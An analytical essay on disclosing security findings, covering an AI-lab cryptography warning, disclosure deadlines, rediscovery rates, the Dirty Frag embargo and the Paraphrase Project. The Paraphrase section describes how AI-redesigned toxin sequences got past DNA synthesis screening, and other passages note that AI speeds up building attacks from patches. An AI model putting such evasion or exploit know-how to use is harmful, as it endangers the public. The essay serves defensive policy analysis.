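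Mozilla's response is the best evidence that the bare warning worked. Nobody had told its engineers what the discovery was. They changed their plans because they assumed that a well-funded state might now be able to break at least one widely used system, and would use that ability against a few valuable targets. In the formula, r was fairly high for Mozilla because the remedy is much the same whichever older system is weak. The other rows are weaker evidence, since people who knew more than the public made at least some of those decisions.

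The warning also came when migration was already under way. In June, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) had told federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a rule requiring new national security purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms was due to start on 1 January. So the warning probably saved some companies a year or two, and a similar warning about a system with no replacement ready would have achieved much less.

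The move to post-quantum cryptography is far from complete. According to Cloudflare figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, 73% of connections from browsers already used post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of origin servers, the machines where websites run, supported it. Post-quantum certificates for public websites did not exist yet. Slightly more than half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to an estimate in UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning*. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and changing the keys now does not protect messages they have already copied.

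### What the silence cost

The RSA-2048 rumour started days before the December warning, so the warning did not cause it. The rumour grew out of the weeks when some people knew about the lattice papers and everyone else knew only that something was being withheld. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called that secrecy shameful, saying it had caused panic over a result that did not need to be kept secret. Mowshowitz disagreed and thought that people would complain about any warning until one turned out to be justified.

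Glazer is right about the lattice papers taken alone. The drafts needed checking, but once reviewers agreed that the attack was impractical, further secrecy added to the speculation and protected nobody. In Mowshowitz's favour, if Anthropic published every harmless result at once and delayed only serious ones, any delay would reveal that a result was serious. A company that usually waits can avoid this.

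People linked the official warning to the wrong discovery. The NSA was telling people to adopt the new standards as fast as possible, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* connected the warning to Anthropic's lattice research, wrongly implying that those standards were the problem. A manager who drew that conclusion might have delayed the change that would help. The companies cleared this up on 5 December with one sentence, which contained nothing that would have helped an attacker on 2 December.

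In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, worries more about haste. He compares the likely result to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can take important systems down. Whether to take that risk depends on how bad the weakness is, and the people who run those systems couldn't find that out. A regional hospital can wait for its normal upgrade if an attack costs a hundred million dollars per key, but should probably accept some disruption if it costs a thousand. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the answer have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

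### Saying less or saying more

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Mallory Knodel argues for saying less. She thinks the rumours damaged trust more than the mathematics did, and that everyone should have waited for Anthropic and CIRG to finish. She finds it ironic that announcing a group to provide calm advice started much of the speculation. On this view, partial hints caused the trouble, and not mentioning a result until the full account is ready would avoid them.

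On 3 December, Knodel assumed the lattice papers were the only findings, so she reassured readers that they were "largely fine". Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed a second, more serious set of findings. Waiting for the full account, though good advice when a theorem will appear next week, doesn't help when the discoverers of a weakness may never publish their method. In the meantime, people keep choosing cryptography for systems that will run for decades.

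A better argument for saying little is that confirming a weakness encourages others to look for it. A foreign laboratory might not spend a fortune on a blogger's guess, but it might if the US government named the algorithm. Google's announcement of its hidden circuits had that effect, but those circuits were for a machine that does not exist. A weakness that could be exploited with ordinary computers would be dangerous as soon as somebody found it.

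Soghoian argues for saying more, starting with the effect on people who had to infer the details from hints. If Valsorda guessed correctly, the advisory revealed the affected system to anyone with a good cryptographer, including every serious attacker, and withholding the name mostly kept it from small organisations. If he guessed wrongly, people are hurrying to replace one system while trusting another that may be weaker. Either way, the agencies could probably have named the affected systems and given a rough range for the cost of an attack at little extra risk. However, only the agencies know how close the method is to being rediscovered.

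CIRG asked AI companies for a different kind of openness, urging them to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Reports of failed attacks help people decide which systems to trust, while attackers learn mainly where not to look. The companies gave a little of this information in their 5 December statement by saying that the NIST standards were unaffected, but they did not say how hard they had tried to break those standards with their models.

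Telling the government first creates a problem because the NSA attacks codes as well as defending them. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had been using them, a question that only people with access to classified information could answer. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. People outside the United States have a further reason for concern, since the first organisation to hear about a weakness in their systems may want to exploit it.

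### Goldwasser on slowing research

A company worried about dangerous results could also stop looking for them. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the report, which is quoted in int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

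Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries, which she distinguishes from slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She considers responsible disclosure essential when a result could threaten systems in use, especially if people need time to assess it and prepare. She also welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers.

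She opposes the second for two reasons. Cryptography became strong through decades of open research in which people tried to break each other's systems, so confidence has to come from surviving attacks. And nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. Such products generally rely on lattices, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in lattices, though her argument about research doesn't depend on that interest.

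The second reason can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose adversaries will find a weakness in eight months, and defenders need twelve months to replace the affected system. If a company finds the weakness and issues a warning now, defenders are exposed for four months. If no company looks, defenders start replacing the system only when attacks begin, and are exposed for at least twelve months. Even if the warning helps adversaries find the weakness in three months instead of eight, defenders are exposed for nine months, which is still less than twelve.

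The result changes if adversaries steal the method. If they steal it next week, defenders are exposed for nearly the whole year and gain almost nothing from the company's work. The result also changes if adversaries could not have found the weakness for many years, because the search then creates the danger much earlier. That looks unlikely here, since OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within months, and if these were the same weaknesses, a third group could probably find them too. Theft is the more serious worry, and the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

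OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their statement to defend testing their models on cryptography. That seems to conflict with Chen's instruction, unless OpenAI meant to restrict such work to a small team. The companies also said they were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers also use commercial models, so unless the companies make exceptions for them, the safeguards will slow down some of the open research that Goldwasser wants to protect, while the companies continue their own testing in private.

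## Embargoes timed to a fix

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said when, or whether, they will publish the methods behind their December warning. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually tells the maintainer at the start when the details will come out, whether on a set date or once a fix is ready.

An embargo with a set end date can expire before the fix is released. On 11 January 2015, Google's Project Zero disclosed a flaw in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft planned to release a patch, and eWeek reported a similar clash with Apple less than two weeks later. Google could have given Microsoft two more days with little harm. But if it waited for every vendor that promised a patch soon, vendors would stop taking its deadline seriously.

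An embargo that lasts until the fix is ready avoids this problem, but a vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it. The people keeping the secret may also be wrong about whether a fix exists. The botulinum toxin's genetic sequence stayed secret because they thought there was no treatment, but the stockpile already contained one.

Most finders therefore combine the two, setting a deadline for the vendor and adding time for users to install the patch. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days and users another 30. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates security reports, allows 45 days by default, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120. The spread suggests that these numbers are conventions rather than estimates of how long a secret lasts.

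### Why deadlines make vendors patch sooner

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor who decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically patches later than is best for society. The planner's best response is to shorten the secret period, and sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure.

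A much simpler model than theirs, with made-up numbers, shows why. Say that finishing a patch in T days costs the vendor 90,000/T, because rushing takes more staff, and that the open flaw costs users 100 a day. The total cost is:

90,000/T + 100T

This is lowest at T = 30. But if the vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses, through complaints and lost customers, it minimises 90,000/T + 25T and takes 60 days. Now the finder promises to publish on day 30, after which attacks will cost users 1,000 a day. Patching on day 60 would then cost the vendor 9,750, compared with 3,750 on day 30, so it meets the deadline.

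In a model by Arora and colleagues, a longer secrecy period does not always improve the patch. This bears on the objection, often raised, that short deadlines produce bad patches, but the result does not come from a study of real patches.

The argument assumes that the vendor could work faster if it wanted to. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and a deadline doesn't give them more time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's programme for finding flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A maintainer who received ten such reports at once, and spent two weeks on each in turn, would have fixed two by day 30 and six by day 90. Under a strict 30-day deadline, eight flaws would become public without a fix. The example is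 pessimistic, because real maintainers can overlap some of this work.

Companies that fix their own code are much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source fixes needing volunteers and outside coordination. Deadlines probably work well for a company like Microsoft and badly for one person who maintains a popular program.

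### Anthropic's new deadlines

Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days for flaws it reports before the end of 2026. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lists the shorter limits for later reports.

| Situation | Limit from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days |
| Any other severity | 45 days |
| The maintainer is making progress and asks for more time | 14 extra days |
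| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, with 7 more on request |
| The maintainer has not replied after 15 days | Anthropic tells an outside coordinator and keeps to the normal deadline |
| A patch is out | 30 more days before full technical details |

A maintainer who hears about a critical flaw on 31 December has until 31 March to fix it, while one who hears on 1 January has until 31 January. Anthropic may extend any of these limits in unusual cases, such as when a fix is exceptionally complex.

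Anthropic's policy is confusing about when it will publish details of a flaw. The company aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, but it also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, complained about the same contradiction in the older policy in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Anthropic means to publish a short warning first and the technical report later, but it would help if the company said so.

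Giving the worst flaws the least time makes sense if attackers are likely to find them soon, but a missed deadline also does the most damage with these flaws. People also disagree about which flaws are the worst. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. This is far less agreement than in April, when contractors closely agreed with the model on 198 reports. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so many flaws that Claude rated as urgent would get 45 days.

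Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. This is considerate, but the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw can sit in Anthropic's own queue for months with no time limit.

### The queue in front of the deadline

The queue is long. The table compares Anthropic's running totals in the May update with those on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

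| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", meaning that it has told the maintainers rather than the public. Coopersmith (2026) explained this usage to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

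The number of reported flaws with no known patch tripled between May and November, even though the share that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The true number of patches is probably somewhat higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, one of six outside security firms normally reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes the report. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94% of them. This work had produced only 1,862 reports. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many are real and that it has lacked the capacity to report them. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic is withholding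 these flaws, though not by choice, and nobody outside the process knows to fix them.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers without passing through the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers wanted everything at once. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement in its disclosure policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report, unless Anthropic's own staff check them. In May, the company described the direct reports as unvetted.

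The firms' 94% also needs some care because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will never fix. Garrity compares it with the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. Of five findings from Mythos Preview, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. Five findings are too few to refute a rate based on thousands, but the rate may well be lower for unusually well-tested projects like curl.

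### A ledger of secrets

While an embargo lasts, outsiders can't check the finder's claims. To address this, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hash commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a file with the project's name, the place in the code, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw. A reader could hardly guess all that, so these files are harder to recover than the hashed title that someone worked out overnight in November.

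An entry starts as a hash and a date. When Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the embargo ends, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the original file so that readers can check it against the hash.

The ledger makes it hard to rewrite or quietly drop a finding, but it is weaker evidence about dates. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and admits that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the file existed by the time the hash first appeared on the page, and Garrity found that Anthropic had added entries in two large batches.

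Garrity made several other complaints. On 9 June, Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit. At the pace of the first two months, reporting all the candidates would have taken about 2.4 years. Around the start of September, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Some of the flaws missing from the ledger may still have been in the waiting period after a patch, but Anthropic had not said whether they were.

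He also doubted the firms' confirmation rate because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry whenever someone edits the file, which changes the hash, and a duplicate of a real flaw is still real. Duplicates can inflate the totals, though. Anthropic's totals fell between October and November because many of the flaws it had reported were copies of its own earlier findings.

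In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote on 8 June that almost nothing had been patched, that the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old and the maintainers were overloaded, which explains the low number of patches. His complaint about trust still applies to the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed by November. Publishing them all would settle the matter but put users at risk. Giving an independent group a random sample would be safer, and outsiders would learn nearly as much.

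### How long a secret lasts

A long queue and a 90-day embargo are both fairly harmless if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If other people find it independently at an average rate of λ, and they turn up at random, the chance that at least one of them finds it within a time t is:

1 − e^(−λt)

The best-known estimate of the rate comes from a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. As Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, explains, they followed 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016 and checked when the underlying flaws became public. The chance within a year was 5.7%, which makes λ about 0.0587 a year. Over 90 days, the formula gives:

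1 − e^(−0.0587 × 90/365) ≈ 1.4%

The figure in the data was under 1%, so the rate was not really constant. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017), Ablon warned that the choice of time interval can change the result considerably. The study also counted flaws that became public, and a spy agency would have kept any flaw it found secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports much higher rediscovery rates than RAND's, based on more than 2,600 flaws. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had more than one finder, and 21.9% of the Android flaws did. More than 60% of the Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, so someone else found at least 13% of the Android flaws within that month. At RAND's rate, the figure would be about 0.5%. The difference is plausible because RAND's flaws came from a private group that chose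 them for attacks, while many people were searching Android at the same time.

A case from spring 2026 looks like another world altogether. In late April a security researcher reported a flaw that let customers of a website take goods without paying, and learned that ten people had already reported it since March. Ten more finders in about six weeks is a rate of 10/42 a day, so after three days the chance is already:

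1 − e^(−(10/42) × 3) ≈ 51%

After 90 days it is practically 100%. The researcher used the case to argue that the 90-day embargo is dead.

One such case can't support that conclusion. The flaw was easy to exploit and was on a public website where many people were hunting for rewards with similar AI tools. A flaw that eleven people found is also more likely to be written about than one that nobody else noticed. The company wasn't named because the flaw was still open, so nobody can check the count. This flaw was rediscovered at roughly 1,500 times RAND's rate, while about 48 times RAND's rate would give a flaw an even chance of rediscovery within 90 days.

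### What maintainers saw in 2026

Maintainers report that AI has made duplicate reports common. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Several other projects have doubts about keeping such flaws secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists three, all programs that run the internet's address system.

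In May the Linux kernel developers changed their rules on AI-assisted bug reports. Under the new text, which Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes, maintainers should treat such findings as public because several researchers tend to find them at once. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. He objected to handling them on a private list partly because reporters there can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time answering the same report repeatedly.

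Not everyone has this experience. ROI AI (2026), a firm that looks for flaws with AI agents, said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project without hearing of a duplicate. This is weak evidence, because if one report in ten were a duplicate, a dozen reports would still contain none more than a quarter of the time.

Duplicate reports also count only the finders who report the flaw. A contributor to the same discussion, oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), pointed out that if the second finder is an attacker, the attacks begin while everyone else is still keeping the embargo. The formula can include a separate rate for attackers. Nobody knows the real ratio of attackers to reporters, but if one attacker had found the payment flaw for every ten people who reported it, the chance that an attacker had it would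 have passed 50% after 29 days.

Two experiments tested rediscovery more directly by giving a model the file that contains a known flaw and checking whether it found the flaw. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran ten cheap models four times on each of 95 flaws that an AI system from the security company AISLE had found in eight open-source projects. A separate model accepted an answer only if it matched the known flaw's location, cause, attack condition and effect. The best model found 65 of the 95. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, mostly in web languages, and none found 11, nearly all in the older language C. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, or less than a dollar per flaw.

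David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, had much less success with six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Three models without internet access each made three attempts at every flaw, and 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. Four of the successes were on a single flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and none of the models found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Judging by the identifiers in the paper, two of the three models dated from mid-2025, so current models would probably do better.

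Both experiments skip the hardest part of an attacker's work, which is searching thousands of files and sorting real flaws from false alarms. AISLE also sells this kind of analysis and benefits if cheap models look capable. But in both experiments, some flaws were very easy to find again and others were very hard, and this variation matters more for embargoes than the average difficulty does.

Garrity counted 18 revealed flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger had 202 fixed flaws at the time, so the share was about 9%, well above 1% and well below 100%. In one case from June, AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it, so two AI systems had found the same flaw. The 9% is only a rough real-world check, because most revealed flaws have been patched and they spent different lengths of time in the queue.

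### Deadlines for easy and hard flaws

A single λ does not capture this difference. If one flaw in five were as easy to find as the payment flaw, and the other four as hard as RAND's, someone else would have found about 10% of all the flaws within three days, 20% within 30 days and 21% within 90. Most of the rediscovery would come early, as it did with Android.

In that case, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would do very little about rediscovery. Other people would find the easy flaws within days and wouldn't find the hard ones before either deadline. The good argument for Anthropic's 30 days comes from Arora and colleagues, who argue that a vendor with money will work faster under a shorter deadline. That argument doesn't apply to overworked volunteers, and how the new policy affects them depends on how generously Anthropic grants extensions and sets its pace.

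The kernel's rule, by contrast, suits flaws that are easy to find, since several people already know about them. But it also reveals hard-to-find flaws to attackers before a fix exists. A maintainer can't always tell from a report which kind of flaw it describes.

A company whose contained agent finds a flaw could test how easily others would find it by running ordinary public models on the same program and counting how many succeed. If most do, the maintainer needs the report immediately, ahead of everything else in the queue. If none do after many attempts, a 90-day embargo is reasonable, and the company could repeat the test each time a better model comes out. The test would cost very little compared with the human checking. Failing to find the flaw wouldn't show that it is safe, though, because attackers may have better models or cleverer prompts.

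### Five days that lasted a few hours

The best-known broken embargo of 2026 covered Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found and named them. The case had little to do with AI. Kim got the idea from Copy Fail, a similar flaw that the security firm Theori had found in April with the help of AI tools, but no AI is known to have found Dirty Frag.

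According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim reported the flaws privately to the Linux kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and also sent patches to a public mailing list for kernel developers. On 7 May Kim told the private list for Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, and they agreed to keep the details secret until 12 May. Also on 7 May, an outsider published the details of one flaw with a working attack, and Kim then published everything with the distributions' agreement.

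The outsider, a developer who uses the name Trevor, told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, 2026) that "anyone can read code commits" and that they had spotted the flaw in a code change, without using AI and without ever having heard of the embargo.

The embargo covered the explanation, but the patch had already been public for a week. An attacker who read the developers' list could have started working from it on 30 April. The distributions, who needed the time most, were not told until 7 May. If Kim had told them first and held back the public patch until they were ready, five days might have been enough.

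In the 8 May message *Dirty Frag*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) said that the latest stable kernels fixed one flaw but no released version fixed the other. Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had patches or workarounds out by then, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Microsoft had already seen a few attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

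It isn't obvious that Kim should have published everything. Trevor had revealed one of the flaws, but neither could be exploited reliably on its own. Kim's full account gave attackers the other and a working way to combine them. Administrators needed the workaround for both flaws, but very few needed the attack. The maintainers had asked Kim to publish, though, and anyone who found the patches on the public list might soon have worked out the rest.

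### Patches that give the flaw away

Dirty Frag is an extreme case of a problem that affects every open-source fix. The events usually happen in this order:

1. The maintainer adds the repair to the public code, where anyone can compare the old lines with the new ones.
2. Attackers use the comparison to work out what was wrong and how to exploit it.
3. Distributions and device makers put the repair into their own updates.
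4. Users install the updates, often weeks later.

AI mainly speeds up the second step. The researcher who reported the payment flaw also read a security patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working demonstration of the flaw it fixed within 30 minutes, with AI doing most of the work. The demonstration only crashed a test program on the researcher's own machine, and React's developers had published an explanation along with the patch. Working from a patch without an explanation, or building a more serious attack, might take longer.

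If half of the users who still need a patch install it every ten days, the average user goes about 14 days without it. An attacker who takes two weeks to work out an attack from the patch can threaten that user for between five and six of those days, while one who takes half an hour can do so for all 14.

On the same assumption, one user in eight would still lack the patch when Anthropic publishes full details after 30 days. Under the old 45-day wait, about one in 23 would have lacked it. Either wait works like a redaction and gets weaker as AI improves.

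The fourth step is also likely to get slower as the number of patches grows, because an administrator who gets five times as many patches as usual will leave some of them for later. A few days before Dirty Frag, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which they would have to install urgent updates across all their systems at once.

### Handling an urgent fix

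A maintainer whose software has an urgent flaw can tell distributors early, release the fix without explaining it, or publish a workaround before the fix is ready.

Warning distributors early addresses the third step, because they can all have updates ready on the day the fix becomes public. But every extra recipient might leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 33% with 40. Big software makers have less need for early warning if they find their own flaws first, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners do, but distributors of open-source software depend on others to warn them.

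Releasing a fix without an explanation used to protect users of a busy project fairly well, because few attackers would read hundreds of code changes to find the one that mattered. An attacker can now use a model to read them all cheaply, while users who don't know the update is urgent leave it until their next routine maintenance. Withholding the explanation still delays attackers longer when a program is closed-source, because they have to compare compiled versions. For open-source programs, a maintainer who has released the fix should normally say it is urgent and hold back only the demonstration.

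Some maintainers also worry that their own AI tools will leak an embargoed flaw. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation suggested writing patches and descriptions for such flaws without AI. According to iTnews, the developer Greg Dahlman replied that these embargoes last two weeks at most, far less than it takes to train a new model, so training is unlikely to expose the flaw to other users before the embargo ends. Dahlman is probably right about training, but a maintainer who pastes the flaw into an online service still has to trust the company that runs it.

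Developers can release a workaround immediately, but attackers can learn from it which part of the program to look at, and it often breaks something. The workaround for Dirty Frag disabled AFS, a shared file system, and IPsec, which many companies use to encrypt traffic between offices. Companies that relied on either had to choose between losing it and staying open to attack.

Arora and colleagues found that workarounds are a reason to shorten the secret period, because some users can protect themselves before there is a patch. They also found that workarounds can increase total harm, since the users who can't apply them are worse off. A bank with a night shift can disable a component within the hour, while a dentist's office may not hear about the problem until its supplier calls. The dentist's office is better off if the maintainer says nothing until the patch is ready, unless attackers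 already know about the flaw. With Dirty Frag, attackers already knew about one of the two flaws. The workaround pointed to the component with the other, though Kim's full account also revealed that flaw.

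## Access limited to vetted researchers

The Linux distributions that heard about Dirty Frag early had a simple kind of vetted access, meant to last only five days. A finding with no complete fix may have to be limited to vetted readers for years, which requires an organisation that can judge applicants, write agreements and pay its staff. The 2012 plan to share the withheld bird flu details failed because no such organisation existed. The best-documented attempt to create one came from the Paraphrase Project, a Microsoft-led study of DNA screening.

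### Toxins in other words

Companies that make DNA to order usually screen each order with software that compares it with known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann to find out whether AI could disguise a toxin well enough to get past this software. A protein is a long chain of small units, and what it does depends largely on the shape it folds into. Quite different chains can fold into nearly the same shape. Protein-design tools can suggest new chains for a given shape, and software that looks for familiar chains may not recognise them.

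People made this discovery using AI tools that anyone could download. No AI agent worked independently, and none of the work took place in a sealed system.

Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of altered versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested them, and the screening software at both companies missed them. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's own page about the work, dates the first report to 27 October 2023. Horvitz and Wittmann showed it to a few trusted people, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders don't know about yet.

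From then on the researchers treated the weakness like a software flaw. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening programs had a fix within a week or two. This fix was probably for ricin, because a larger team then spent months testing 62 toxins and ten viral proteins and writing more general updates. Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and where to get the new software. The consortium has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries.

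In the meantime the team had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that they could tell anyone who had the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, compared this to not building a door behind someone who is already in the room. Their criterion is a good test of how much a person would gain from the details, but it doesn't test whether the person had ever thought of the experiment, and the idea was a large part of the discovery.

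The updates greatly improved detection. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one screening tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned toxins before the updates, and that average detection afterward was 72%. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives a figure of 97% instead, and Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* likewise reports that the updated software missed about 3%.

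The two figures probably measure different things. The team had generated roughly 76,000 designs, many of them unlikely to work, and cared most about catching the others. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), the paper that *Science* eventually published, emphasises the improvement for designs likely to keep the original protein's function. The 97% probably applies to that smaller group.

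Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not easily produce a protein that both works and differs enough to escape the updated software. The paper also reports a test of whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four screening tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use these tools, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing, but outsiders need the data to run them.

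### Publishing in tiers

Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's account. Some experts thought nobody could build defences without the details, and others thought the team should never share them. The team posted a cautious version of the paper in December 2024, but the reviewers at *Science* wanted some of the details it left out.

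The paper published on 2 October 2025 contained much more information than the first version. The team gave the remaining material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which shares it with approved researchers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says this was probably the first time a leading scientific journal had formally accepted tiered access as a way to handle an information hazard.

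Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained that the team considered how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do. They sorted the material into three tiers:

- The redesigned sequences would save an attacker the work of setting up the design tools.
- The sequences together with the screening results would help quite a bit more.
- The complete code would give an attacker the whole process ready-made.

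The screening results matter so much because an attacker can't easily produce them. If an updated tool misses 3% of the designs, someone who picks one at random has a 3% chance of getting past it and will otherwise set off an alarm. Someone with the results can pick a design that the tool missed.

The sequences alone are easier to replace. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, points out that openly available protein-design tools have almost no safeguards, so anyone who can use them can make new sequences. Ticong also notes that some DNA makers don't screen orders at all, and an attacker who found one wouldn't need to disguise a sequence. The remaining risk of sharing this data therefore depends partly on companies that weren't involved in the study.

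### Running the scheme

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian wants most requests to succeed. The committee looks mainly for reasons to refuse, and applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. Anyone refused gets a list of the reasons and can dispute them.

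IBBIS does not seem to have published how many requests it has granted or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether it grants access as generously as Alexanian hopes. It could copy Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical-trial data, whose *reasons for denial* lists the title of each refused request, the company that supplied the data, and why the request was refused.

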